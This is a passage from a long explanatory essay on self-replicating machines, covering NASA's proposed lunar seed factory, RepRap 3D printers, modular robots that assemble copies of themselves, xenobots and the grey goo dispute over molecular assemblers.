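NASA never built the factory, and the study contains most of the likely reasons. The technology was immature, the team could not say which mission would need replication first, and a final design still required much research. Freitas (1981), who presented the growing factory separately, claimed only that existing automation made the *design* of one feasible. NASA also had no rocket that could deliver the seed. The last Saturn V had flown in 1973, and the space shuttle could reach only low Earth orbit.

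The economics were also doubtful. The team calculated that a fully grown factory could repay its cost in about two days, assuming 10 percent inflation. But investors would first have had to wait 20 years, then find buyers for a thousand times the seed's yearly output at unchanged prices.

The team wanted to begin with a demonstration on Earth. A robot arm would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to build another, which the team called the "fertility test". The robot would next also make useful products. It would then have to work from only metal bars, ingots and sheets, and finally from only ore and soil. The team expected each of those last two stages to be much harder than the one before.

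### Smaller seeds and space probes

Most later proposals gave up on starting with full closure. *Autonomous Construction And Manufacturing* (2000) considered partly self-replicating robots for building huge power stations in space, at a time when lifting material into orbit cost tens of thousands of dollars a pound. In 2002 and 2003, NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts funded four early studies related to replicating systems. The 2004 survey by Freitas and Merkle compared replicators of every size, from molecular machines to whole factories, with the lunar factory as one of many possible designs.

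In 2012 Philip Metzger and colleagues at NASA proposed a plan based on partial closure. Their model starts with simple machines that people operate from Earth and that cannot fully replicate. Each generation makes a larger share of the next one's parts, until after about 20 years the industry needs nothing from Earth and can run itself. In their basic case, 12 tonnes of equipment landed on the Moon grow into 156 tonnes, including 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes landed and faster manufacturing, the total could reach 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. These figures come from a simple model. No project to build a complete replicating factory on the Moon appears to have funding in 2026.

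This gradual approach reduces the cost of the first landing and keeps people in control for longer, because early generations need operators and supplies. But the plan eventually removes the need for either.

Self-replicating space probes would need to be far more independent. In 1980 Freitas described a probe that would carry a seed factory of roughly 440 tonnes to another star. The factory would spend 500 years building up an industry there and then make more probes. Freitas and Gilbreath estimate that such probes could explore the whole galaxy in less than a million years. Their numbers would grow exponentially only at first. Later they would depend on how fast the probes could reach new stars, according to

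N = (4/3) π d (VT)³

where d is the density of usable sites, V the speed at which the probes spread, and T the time since they began. Each doubling of the elapsed time then gives only eight times as many probes, however fast each one can replicate.

The physicist Frank Tipler used these short travel times in 1981 to argue that no other intelligent species exists in the galaxy, since otherwise its probes would already be here. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that an intelligent species would see the danger of such probes and refuse to build them, but this would have to be true of every species. Tipler's argument depends on machines that can copy themselves for thousands of generations from whatever they find, which nobody has shown to be possible.

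Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein published a more modest design in 2021, in which probes would replicate 70 percent of their mass. The first probes would carry the chips, solar cells and other circuitry for their descendants. The parts for ten copies would have three times the mass of a probe, and replication would end when these parts ran out.

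## RepRap, a 3D printer that prints its own parts

In 2005 Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, began work on RepRap, short for "replicating rapid prototyper", a 3D printer meant to print as many of its own parts as possible. People would buy the other parts and assemble it. The designers of the lunar factory had tried to do without people as far as they could, but Bowyer thought this was the wrong aim for a machine on Earth. He told 3DSourced that the idea for RepRap came to him after his university gave him a large equipment grant and he bought a couple of commercial 3D printers. They could make such varied shapes that he thought a printer might well make a good fraction of its own parts.

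*RepRap*, the project's main paper (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), explains Bowyer's reasoning. Nearly every living species depends on others to survive and breed, and the few microbes that can live alone on bare minerals are a tiny minority. Bowyer saw no reason to copy a strategy, reproducing alone, that has become so rare in nature. Machines are better than people at making shapes accurately and repeatably but worse at assembly, so he had the machine print the parts and people assemble them, much as Butler's clover relies on the bumblebee to reproduce. Bowyer also noted, as Butler had not, that the bee gets nectar in return. RepRap's owners would get whatever else the machine could print, such as combs and coat hooks.

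### How the printer works and what it copied

A motor pushes a plastic filament 3 millimetres thick into a heated nozzle with a half-millimetre hole. A computer slices the design into thin layers and instructs the printer, which moves the nozzle to lay down the molten plastic one layer at a time. Bowyer chose this process largely because the printer might be able to make most of the equipment for it. A milling machine needs a heavy base to withstand the cutting forces, and other kinds of 3D printer need lasers or ink-jet heads, which are much harder to make than a nozzle.

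The first production model, Darwin, dates from May 2007, and a commercial printer made its plastic parts. That machine then printed the plastic parts for a second Darwin. On 29 May 2008, the second machine printed its first part, a belt tensioner, in about 20 minutes. The second machine worked as well as the first, and Jones and colleagues concluded that RepRap was an "assisted" self-replicating machine.

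A single part would not have been enough for the NASA team's fertility test. But the second Darwin had the same equipment as the first, and owners were soon printing full sets of parts for other people. Wade Bortz, a Canadian, sold the first set to two men in Toronto for a case of beer.

### Four answers to one question

The project's usual figure for closure is 48 percent. Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, got it by counting the parts of the second Darwin, excluding fasteners. Nuts, bolts and washers make up 73 percent of all the parts, and including them lowers the printed share to 13 percent.

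The printed parts' share of a machine's mass can be estimated from figures that Jones and colleagues give for Darwin and its successor, Mendel. Mendel weighs 7 kilograms and contains 1,110 millilitres of printed parts. If these were solid PLA, a plastic that weighs about 1.24 grams per millilitre, they would weigh 1.4 kilograms, or 20 percent of the machine. The estimate of their share by value assumes that filament costs €30 a kilogram and divides the cost of the plastic by the total cost of materials, which is €500 for Darwin and €350 for Mendel.

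| Measure | Darwin: share printed | Mendel: share printed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts, without fasteners | 48% | 48% |
| Number of parts, with fasteners | 13% | not given |
| Mass (estimate, at most) | 11% | 20% |
| Value of materials (estimate) | 9% | 12% |

Mendel's designers nearly doubled the printed share by mass, mainly by making the rest of the machine lighter, but the share by count did not change. Counting parts can also mislead because the share can rise even when the printer makes almost nothing new. The team pointed out that gluing the printer together instead of bolting it would raise the share by count from 13 percent towards 48 percent, but would make repairs harder.

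RepRap's vitamin parts fall into a few groups.

| Bought parts | Why they stayed outside |
|---|---|
| Steel rods, screws, nuts, bearings | Hardware shops sell most of them cheaply |
| Motors | Cheap and common, but hard to print because they need magnets and wire coils |
| Nozzle, heater and insulation | They must withstand heat that melts the printer's own plastic |
| Chips and other electronics | The team hoped to print the wiring but expected to plug in the chips |

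In a conference talk, *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper*, Bowyer (2006) said he would not "labour extravagantly" to have the machine make simple, cheap parts such as screws and motors. The team's rule was that anything the printer couldn't make had to be cheap and available worldwide, because hard-to-find parts would make copying less likely. This was sensible if the aim was to spread the machine, but it means RepRap was never a serious attempt at full closure. Owners also had to supply a computer, measuring tools and the plastic. In principle they could make PLA from home-grown starch, although one step requires drying lactic acid until it contains less than one part water in 10 million.

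Sells thought that an adapted design could raise the share of parts RepRap printed, excluding fasteners, to 67 percent fairly soon, and that new tools for printing resin, metal alloy and flexible plastic could raise it to 94 percent. He did not expect RepRap to print motors, cable, the heating element and some of the electronics until the far future, so even at 94 percent it would need outside industry to supply them.

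### How users changed the design

RepRap spread as a set of free design files that anyone could copy. The licence required people who distributed an improved version to share it on the same terms. Bowyer told TechRadar, in *The 3D printers that print themselves*, that closing off a self-replicating machine would mean trying to stop the one thing it was designed to do.

The files do the job of von Neumann's tape, so later printers inherit an owner's improvement only if someone adds it to the files. Unlike random mutations, these changes are meant to improve the machine, and Bowyer compared the process to breeding cattle from wild aurochs. Another advantage over natural inheritance is that an old printer can print the parts for the newest design.

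The mechanism that feeds the filament changed twice. The first version gripped the plastic between four pairs of wheels and was heavy and complicated. Vik Olliver, a team member in New Zealand, replaced the wheels with a threaded rod, the only moving part apart from the motor and the plastic. After the project changed to a harder, less slippery plastic, a simple wheel worked, and the Mendel printer used one. Olliver also tried PLA because it comes from plants, and found that it hardly warped as it cooled. Outside the team, a father and son cut the whole design from wood. In South Africa, Quentin Harley designed a printer with a jointed arm, partly because the parts for existing designs were hard to get there.

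Bowyer expected this kind of evolution to gradually shorten the list of bought parts, and sometimes it did. Some Mendel owners replaced the printer's rolling bearings with plain ones, which raised the printed share to 57 percent by count. RepRap Snappy, a later design, uses printed gears and racks instead of belts and reaches 73 percent by volume. Its printed share would be lower by weight, because plastic is less dense than steel.

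But many users cared more about having a good printer than one that could copy itself. MakerBot in New York and Bits From Bytes in Britain sold printers with laser-cut frames. These printers, which RepRap users called "RepStraps", could print all the plastic parts for a RepRap but few of their own. A design could lose most of its ability to copy itself and still spread, because a factory made the copies. MakerBot had sold more than 100,000 printers by 2016.

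### A machine for everyone in a month

In his 2006 talk, Bowyer compared RepRap with an injection moulding machine that makes 10,000 combs an hour. If a RepRap made one copy of itself and one comb a day, and every copy did the same, there would be 262,144 printers after 18 days, together making more combs a day than the moulding machine. After 33 days there would be enough printers for everyone on Earth in 2006.

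Bowyer said that this growth would hit resource limits well before the month was out, and that RepRap would probably not change the world because most research projects don't. But he thought widespread copying would make the machine almost worthless to sell. He argued that no company would want to sell RepRaps because it would sell only one. A buyer who paid €1,000 for it could sell copies for €900, their buyers could sell copies for €800, and so on until the price fell to the cost of the raw materials.

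At the start of 2008 there were four RepRaps. Two and a half years later, Jones and colleagues estimated about 4,500 machines of this family, which works out at one doubling every three months. They could not tell how many were RepRaps with parts from another RepRap and how many were RepStraps, so the true rate of replication was lower. Growth then slowed. In October 2011, AIwire (2011) cited a count of just over 6,000 RepRaps, whereas another 15 months of doubling at the earlier rate would have given more than 100,000. Both counts are rough, but the gap is too large for counting errors to explain.

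At its normal speed, Mendel needed about three days to print a full set of parts. By Bowyer's arithmetic, copying at that rate would produce a printer for everyone in about 100 days, so slow printing wasn't the main problem. Motors and rods were not scarce either, because factories already made them in large numbers for other uses.

Too few people were willing to do the work of copying the printer. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reported that "almost nobody is replicating". Each copy needed a few hundred dollars' worth of motors and electronics, and each working printer needed a lot of maintenance. Owners used their printing time for things they wanted or for better parts for their own machines, and few wanted a second printer of the same kind. Printing the goods that Bowyer compared to nectar therefore took up machine time that could have gone to copying the printer.

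Bowyer also gave too little weight to the bought parts and the labour in his argument about price. If plastic is only about 12 percent of the cost of materials, an owner who prints the plastic parts at home saves little compared with a company that buys motors in bulk and makes frames in a factory. Bowyer later told HackSpace, a magazine published by Raspberry Pi, that people can take production back into their homes if it is cheap enough and automated enough to need little of their attention. However, early RepRaps took a lot of attention to assemble and adjust.

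### Prusa's print farm

The largest production loop to come out of RepRap is in the factory of Prusa Research, which makes many of the plastic parts for its new printers on a "farm" of its own printers. Josef Prusa joined RepRap as a student in Prague in 2009 and founded the company in 2012. According to Prusa Research's *A quick look to our printing farm* (2018), the farm had 300 printers in early 2018, and 15 workers removed the finished parts. For 2026, iDNES.cz's *3D tisk proměňuje kreativitu i medicínu, líčí manažerka* gives a count of 650 printers, while Lupa.cz's *V útrobách Prusa Research* gives about 800 and reports that the company is preparing space for hundreds more.

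Lupa.cz also reports that in 2025 the company made 122,359 printers and the farm printed more than 10 million plastic parts. The farm uses about 7 tonnes of filament a month. Even if all of it went into new printers, that would be only about 0.7 kilograms per printer.

According to Prusa Research's *About us*, one printer can make the full set of plastic parts for the MK3S+, an older model, in 27 hours. The company's printer farm took about eight years to grow from 300 printers to 800, a doubling time of roughly six years. If it doubled every 27 hours, it would grow about a hundred-million-fold in a month. The company makes 800 printers in less than three days, but it sells nearly everything it makes.

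People and outside suppliers still do much of the work. The company has nearly 1,200 employees, and customers can buy some models as kits and assemble them at home. 3D Printing Industry's *Inside the Hive* (2024) reports that the company has its own line for putting components onto circuit boards but buys the chips, which are European. A robot that the staff call Pacman, made of printed parts and aluminium bars, sorts and packs components. Its designers had not documented the first one properly, so they had to study it closely to build more, which is the kind of inspection that von Neumann's tape was meant to avoid.

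The company prints its own parts mainly because it can change a design and start shipping the improved part within hours, whereas a new mould can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Once it is sure that a part will not change, it switches to injection moulding, so a successful design can reduce the share of parts that the printers make for one another.

3D printing at home did become common, though mostly through ordinary manufacturing and sales. VICE's *Looking for a More User-Friendly 3D Printer Than Bambu?* describes a home market dominated by Chinese brands such as Bambu Lab and Creality. *Bambu Lab Says 2025 Was a Breakout Year* reports that the company's design-sharing website has about 10 million monthly users, by the company's own count.

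RepRaps multiplied only while people found them worth building, and the same is true of Prusa's printers. Early in 2026 the company's sales were below 90 percent of its target, and it cut about 70 jobs outside production, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Prusa Research poprvé v historii propouští*. The factory still could not keep up with orders for some models. Bowyer's team acknowledged that by 2011 it had lost control of the RepRap design, since anyone could copy and change the files. But nobody needed to be able to switch the machines off to limit their numbers, because people had to pay for and assemble the parts of every new printer.

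## Modular robots that assemble copies of themselves

RepRap makes parts that people assemble, whereas modular robots assemble copies of themselves from modules that people make. The modules are finished building blocks that usually contain motors and electronics, and a robot built from a few of them joins others into a second robot. Researchers have worked on this kind of copying since the 1950s, starting with very simple devices.

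### Hooked blocks and model trains

In 1957 the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger described wooden blocks with hooks, made in two shapes, A and B. When they put loose blocks in a long box and shook it from side to side, the blocks knocked together without hooking. But if the box also held an A already hooked to a B, that pair sat at a tilt and tilted the loose blocks it struck, which made them hook together. The new pairs had the same order as the original, whether AB or BA.

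Nobody steers the blocks, and the shaking supplies all the energy. Each new pair can start another, so copying continues until the loose blocks run out. However, a pair can pass on only one of two patterns, and the process resembles crystal growth, which von Neumann wanted to exclude.

The chemist Homer Jacobson came closer to construction in 1958 with a model railway. Self-propelled cars of two kinds, heads and tails, ran around a loop of track with several sidings. A head and a tail standing together on one siding could switch the track at the next siding to let in a passing head and then a passing tail. The new pair could then do the same for the siding after it, until all the sidings were full. Unlike the Penroses' blocks, Jacobson's pairs followed a sequence of steps, but they relied heavily on the track to bring the cars past and line them up.

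### Cubes from a feeding station

Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and two colleagues at Cornell University described the best-known robot of this kind in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, published in *Nature* in 2005. The robot was a tower of four identical cubes. According to *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007), each cube weighed 625 grams and had a motor that swivelled one half of it against the other. This let the tower bend at a right angle, pick up a new cube from a feeding station and set it down where the copy was to stand. The growing copy also bent to help with its own construction. The whole process took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*.

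Nobody steered the robot; every cube carried a microprocessor with the full list of steps, and sensors registered when a new cube was in place. Plates in the floor supplied the power, and The Engineer noted that the robot could replicate only if the researchers kept feeding it cubes. Lipson told Live Science that robots with more cubes were possible in principle but difficult in practice. In 2007 the team still hoped to get the copies to copy themselves, "ideally through several generations".

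Two and a half minutes is how long assembly takes, not how long the number of robots takes to double. If the number doubled that often, one robot would become almost 17 million in an hour. Those robots would contain 67 million cubes with a total mass of about 42,000 tonnes, and somebody would have to make all of those cubes within the hour.

The Cornell team also used a computer to design robots that could copy themselves. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best designs, first searched for a flat shape that could reach the loose modules around it. It then searched for a sequence of moves that would set those modules down in the same shape. It found three designs able to make complete copies. Zykov suggested that a spacecraft could carry crates of spare cubes and have its robots assemble whatever robot an unexpected problem required.

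Gregory Chirikjian's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University worked towards using simpler parts. It began with Lego prototypes, and a person steered the first by remote control, according to *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (Alattas, Patel and Sobh, 2017). *Robotic self-replication* (Lee and Chirikjian, 2007) describes a robot that assembled six subsystems into an exact working copy of itself. The subsystems lay in a "partially structured" setting, meaning the layout of the workspace helped the robot.

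*Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control* (Eno, Mace and colleagues, 2007) describes a robot from the same laboratory that needed no computer. This removes one vitamin part, the processor, but a robot with less information on board needs more guidance from its surroundings, much as Jacobson's cars relied on their track.

### Robots made of the blocks they build with

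Neil Gershenfeld's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants robots to build large, light structures from small lattice blocks called voxels. The robots walk over the structure like inchworms. Because their own bodies consist of similar blocks, one robot could in principle build more robots to speed up the work.

Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022), in *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, calculated how much time robots could save by building more robots before starting a task. A solid cube with *n* blocks along each side contains *n*³ blocks, and the average trip from the supply point grows in proportion to *n*, so one robot needs a time proportional to *n*⁴ to build it. If that robot first builds a team of *n* robots, the time becomes proportional to *n*³. If the team also includes larger robots that carry many blocks in one trip, it becomes proportional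 to *n*². Doubling the side of the cube then makes the job take 4 times as long, compared with 16 times for a single robot.

The gains look smaller when measured per robot. In simulations of a cone-shaped structure, the best mix of robots placed 9 to 80 percent more blocks per robot than a single robot did. Larger teams always finished sooner, but each robot in them got less done.

A central computer decides whether a robot should work on the structure, build another robot or build a bigger one. The robots receive one task at a time and communicate with the computer only at the supply points. Switching off the computer would therefore soon stop the whole team, however many robots it had. The robots are controlled through information from outside, as in the broadcast architecture that Freitas and Merkle describe.

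The group had built the blocks and a robot by 2022, but the robot copied itself only in simulation. MIT News reported that a fully autonomous version was still years away. One reason was that magnets held the modules together, and the group later found these joints too weak for the robot to assemble another robot.

In 2024 Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, replaced the magnetic joints with solder and showed one real robot assembling another. The second robot had eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. The work went like this:

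1. A person places a module at the feeding point, and the robot picks it up and sets it down. The first module contains the new robot's main controller, which then needs a power cable.
2. The robot stacks the next module on top. Small heaters in the new robot melt the solder between the two, which then cools and hardens.
3. After several modules, the first robot can no longer reach the top. The unfinished robot bends down to take the next module, then moves out of the way.

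Each solder joint took about six minutes, so the seven joints between the modules would alone take around 40 minutes. A central computer planned the movements in advance. The two robots then built a short beam together, but Smith and colleagues do not report a third robot. In a separate walking test, 7.1 percent of attempts failed, mostly because the robot could not detect that a step had gone wrong.

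The group's next robot, described in *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025), also has solder joints and is meant to let a starter robot "eventually" assemble more robots. In *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026), a NASA workshop report, Gershenfeld still lists self-reproducing robots as something he is working on.

### Growing by absorbing parts

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group built robots from bars that can lengthen and shorten. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), a preprint published in a journal the following year, uses its title as the name for robots that grow by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots. It sets two conditions. The robots may receive only energy and more of the same modules, and only robots made of those modules may physically help them.

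Each bar, or Truss Link, is 28 centimetres long when contracted and can extend to 43. It has a magnet at each end that can turn to meet another magnet from almost any angle. In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then combined. The combined robot crawled over a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which increased its speed down a slope by about two-thirds.

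A human operator steered all of this from a keyboard. The step from flat shape to tetrahedron was particularly difficult, and over 37 attempts the researchers kept adjusting the surroundings while the operator learned the controls. The first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

The team also tried random movement in simulation. None of 2,000 runs, each lasting 20 simulated minutes, produced a tetrahedron. Wyder and colleagues argue that more runs would eventually have produced one, since the physical robot showed that the step was possible. They conclude that the bars could grow without guidance. They may be right, but 2,000 failures suggest that such growth would be very slow.

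An existing robot can make the next one easier to form. In one experiment, a tetrahedral robot with a walking stick stood on a platform, lowered the stick through a slot, and lifted a flat arrangement of bars from below until their loose ends met. A new tetrahedron crawled away about ten minutes after the start. The team changed the set-up repeatedly over 61 trials, and the final version worked in three out of ten attempts.

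The new robot had six bars and its helper had seven, so it was not a copy. In the earlier experiment, a tetrahedron had picked up a seventh bar for itself, so each step of a full cycle has worked separately. But the researchers do not report running the whole cycle, in which a new robot picks up its own seventh bar and then helps raise another robot.

### Robotic budding

In October 2026 the same laboratory reported robots that do make matching copies of themselves. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a module with two triangular segments that can lie flat or fold up. Three modules form a "trilobite", named after the extinct sea animal, and five form a "seal" with a pair of rear flippers.

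At the start, a complete seal stands near five loose modules. An operator watches it and uses a web browser to make it take one step forward, turn left or turn right. When the seal gets close enough to a module, magnets pull the two together. The attraction falls with the fourth power of distance, so halving the gap makes the pull 16 times as strong. The magnets can therefore complete a connection that the operator has only roughly lined up. Any end of a module can attach to any end of another, which also makes steering easier.

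After collecting all five modules, the seal is part of a joined body of ten. The new modules fold themselves up into a second seal. The operator then starts a programmed sequence in which the two halves move against each other until the magnets between them let go. The paper writes the process as

R(O) + E → R(O ∪ E) → R(O) + R(E)

O is the set of *n* modules in the parent, E is the set of *n* loose modules, and R means a connected robot made from a set. The first arrow represents collecting, joining and folding. The second arrow represents the separation, which leaves the parent with its original modules and an offspring made of the new ones.

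To check the copy, the paper represents each robot as a diagram with a point for every module and a line for every connection. Parent and offspring must both have the same diagram as the intended shape. This is necessary but not sufficient, because a flat chain of modules and a folded seal can have identical diagrams. A second measure records where the modules ended up:

σ = (original modules still in the parent + new modules in the offspring) / 2*n*

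For the seal, σ is (5 + 5)/10 = 1. If parent and offspring had exchanged one module each, it would be 0.8. Because σ is 1, the paper calls the process budding, in which a parent keeps its body and grows a new individual from other material. A dividing cell shares its material between two daughters. σ does not measure how well the copy works or how much help it needed.

The evidence is one successful demonstration for each shape. The procedure included timing the collection of modules, but the paper gives no time for either copy. The operator judged by eye whether modules had connected. The offspring has the same equipment as its parent and could turn on command, but nobody has tested whether it can make another copy. Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary and say the next steps are autonomous control, repeated trials and a second generation.

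The budding robots need less from their surroundings than the Cornell cubes did. They carry batteries and collect modules scattered on an ordinary surface, whereas the cubes needed a powered floor and feeding stations. But the budding robots depend on a person for every step and turn, while the cubes followed a program. It is hard to call the budding robots clear progress towards self-replication until they can find their modules without an operator.

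### Frog cells and later generations

Robots made of living cells have gone through more generations of copying. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues reported that "xenobots", swimming clusters of cells from frog embryos, could gather other cells into new clusters. The researchers put 12 xenobots in a dish with loose frog stem cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles, where the cells stuck together. Over five days, piles that were large enough grew tiny beating hairs that let them swim. No new swimmers formed without xenobots in the dish.

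The researchers then moved the offspring to a new dish with a fresh supply of cells. The process ended after one generation in four of five trials and after two in the fifth. The offspring became smaller and fewer with each generation, until they were too small to develop into swimmers.

A computer search found that parent xenobots shaped like a C, or like Pac-Man, should reproduce better. Blackiston made some, and their line continued to great-great-grandchildren, according to the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*. But their offspring were balls, because nothing in the cells describes the C shape. The improvement is not inherited, just as a change to the body of von Neumann's robot is not, so the xenobots' way of copying could not by itself preserve a better design.

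### What is inside a module

A frog stem cell is by far the most complicated building block in any of these experiments. It contains a whole genome, the machinery to read it and a store of energy from the egg, all of which a frog had to make. The robots' modules are much simpler, but they too contain nearly all the parts of the finished machine that are hard to make.

| Robot | Modules in one copy | Inside a typical module |
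|---|---|---|
| Cornell tower | 4 | Motor, microprocessor, sensors, connectors |
| MIT inchworm | 8 | Motor, microcontroller, circuit boards with solder heaters |
| Columbia tetrahedron | 6 | Two motors, batteries, wireless electronics, magnets |
| Columbia seal | 5 | Two motors, battery, wireless microcontroller, ten magnets |

Researchers give the modules magnets or shaped joints because small robots are imprecise. These connectors correct position errors, so the robot only has to bring each module roughly to the right place. Using a few large modules also keeps the number of steps low. If each connection succeeds 99 percent of the time, a copy that needs five connections will be assembled correctly in 95 percent of attempts, but one that needs 500 will be correct in fewer than 1 percent, unless the robot building it can find and repair mistakes.

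The robots make none of their own modules, so their closure of parts is zero by count, mass or value. People also supply much of the know-how by programming the modules beforehand and, in the Columbia experiments, steering the robots.

*Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* presents the Cornell team's case for building with many identical units. Organisms build themselves from only 20 kinds of amino acid, and one organism may contain up to 10²⁰ of these molecules. This is a good argument for using few kinds of part, but not for using complicated ones, since an amino acid has fewer than 30 atoms, while each of the team's cubes contains a motor and a microprocessor.

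Making a module takes a workshop and a long chain of suppliers. For their 2022 robot, Abdel-Rahman and colleagues ordered circuit boards and servo motors. They cut plastic faces with a laser, milled the control boards, and printed other parts on two kinds of 3D printer. They also needed solder, glue and magnets. A robot that made its own modules would have to operate all of these tools, and to replicate without outside supplies it would have to make the tools too.

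The bought components are even harder to make. RepRap could not make its own motors and chips either. The strong magnets in the budding robots need neodymium, which someone must mine, separate from similar metals, alloy and magnetise. A lithium battery needs purified chemicals and must be kept dry during manufacture. The Truss Link is a simple bar built from standard components, but its materials cost more than $200, so the materials for a six-bar tetrahedron cost more than $1,200.

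Designers could make these robots more self-sufficient by using smaller and simpler parts. Wyder and colleagues hope to build robots from millions of microscopic modules, and the MIT group has suggested replacing ordinary motors with many tiny actuators that have only two positions. Simpler parts would be easier for a machine to make, but the robot would have to join many more of them, and assembly errors would matter more. Experiments so far have mostly avoided that problem by using a few complicated parts.

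In *Robotic Self-Replication*, Moses and Chirikjian (2019) review what robots would need to replicate from raw materials, and they expect newer manufacturing methods such as 3D printing to help. A printer could make the frames of most of these modules today, but not the chips or batteries. The robots are still at the first stage of the demonstrations that the NASA team proposed in 1980, in which they assemble copies from finished parts. At a later stage, a robot would have to start from metal bars and sheets and do the work that people now do before the experiment begins.

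## Molecular assemblers and the grey goo dispute

In "Engines of Creation" (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described an "assembler", a machine smaller than a living cell that would build with molecules instead of ready-made modules and could build more assemblers. He warned that such machines might escape and consume everything alive on Earth. Others had already worried about runaway machines, including Moore in 1956 and, according to Freitas and Merkle, the physicist Freeman Dyson in a 1972 lecture. But Drexler's warning led to what was probably the first public dispute about self-replicating machines escaping human control.

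### A factory smaller than a cell

Freitas and Merkle reproduce a passage that describes the basic assembler as a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, about a million atoms in all. Conveyors bring it small molecules, some as fuel and some as building material. Its instructions are on a tape, a long molecule with bumps that work like the holes in punched paper. A reader turns the bumps into signals that move the arm and change the tool at its tip. The arm presses each molecule against the unfinished structure, and a chemical reaction bonds it there.

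A complete replicator would also need extra arms, equipment for processing chemicals and a simple computer. Drexler put the total at under 150 million atoms and assumed a billion to be safe. A machine that placed a million atoms a second could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium takes. He considered that speed modest because an assembler's arm would be about 50 million times shorter than a human arm and so could move back and forth about 50 million times as often.

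Drexler's design has much in common with von Neumann's. Drexler wrote that the tape would include instructions for making the tape itself. Taken literally, this leads to the endless regress that von Neumann avoided, but the machine could copy the tape instead.

### A tonne in less than a day

Drexler imagined one replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. A billion atoms as heavy as carbon have a mass of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. With a doubling time of 1,000 seconds, the numbers grow like this:

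| Elapsed time | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours 20 minutes | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |
| 29 hours 27 minutes | 106 | 8 × 10³¹ | 1.6 trillion tonnes |

Living things contain about 1.1 trillion tonnes of carbon in total, which the replicators would use up shortly before the time in the last row. Three hours earlier, they would have used less than a thousandth of it.

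In the "grey goo" scenario, Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread on the wind like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. They need not be grey or gooey; he used the name to make the point that machines able to wipe out life might still be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass. He also thought a simple laboratory accident could start the process.

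The table assumes that every replicator always has fuel and the right molecules within reach, and can get rid of its heat. This might be true for a while in a well-stirred bottle. Outside such a bottle, crowding would soon confine most of the growth to the edges, as it would for the lunar factory.

### Joy's essay and Freitas's estimates

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought these fears to a wide public in April 2000 with an essay in Wired, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that engineered organisms, nanomachines and robots pose a danger that bombs do not, because they can multiply. According to *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007), his solution was to "relinquish" the technologies, meaning to stop developing them.

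Hughes writes that the essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of them, ETC, demanded a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until scientists had dealt with the safety issues. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* names the activists Jeremy Rifkin and Kirkpatrick Sale among the field's opponents. In 2002 Michael Crichton made nanomachines the villains of his novel "Prey". Dyson, despite his own early warning, wrote a sceptical review titled "The Future Needs Us!"

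Relinquishment would work only if every country and laboratory complied. Drexler saw the same danger but argued that the United States and its allies had to do the research because others might misuse it.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, made a first attempt to quantify the threat of "ecophagy", or eating the environment. He estimated that the smallest replicator able to live on organic matter would have about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If such machines started out evenly spread through the living world and heat were no obstacle, they could convert it in about two hours.

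Self-replicating machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one place. Releasing them from a million evenly spaced sites would cut that to about 40 minutes, but only someone trying to spread them worldwide would set up that many sites.

Shortages of materials would also slow replicators. The nanomachine designs of the time needed much more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. The lunar factory had the same problem with copper. Rock has plenty of silicon and aluminium but very little usable energy. Freitas was mainly concerned about living matter because it would supply replicators with both carbon and fuel.

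Heat sets a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of nanomachines would release about 100 megajoules. In the example above, the last doubling before the carbon ran out would take 17 minutes and release about 300 times as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun in that time. By his formula, the Earth's surface would reach roughly 900°C, and the replicators' food would burn. The last doubling would have to take about 20 months to keep the warming to 4°C, which he thought climate monitoring would detect immediately.

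That figure is probably too long. It depends on the replicators releasing 5 × 10²³ joules in the last doubling, but Freitas also estimates that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules, and half of the biosphere would be gone before that doubling began. Sunlight could supply more energy, but that energy would have warmed the ground anyway. With only the remaining half of the biosphere as fuel, a last doubling of about two months would cause the same warming, which would still give people time to notice, but much less.

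Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could catch every version of the scenario early. Replicators on the seabed, for example, would warm the water measurably before they had used a billionth of the ocean's available carbon. In the "grey dust" scenario, solar-powered machines would float in the air and build copies of themselves from it. Starting from one machine, they could block out the Sun in two days, going from blocking 1 percent of sunlight to blocking all of it in the last three and a half hours. They would then shade one another, so their growth would no longer be exponential. Sensitive dust monitors might detect them earlier.

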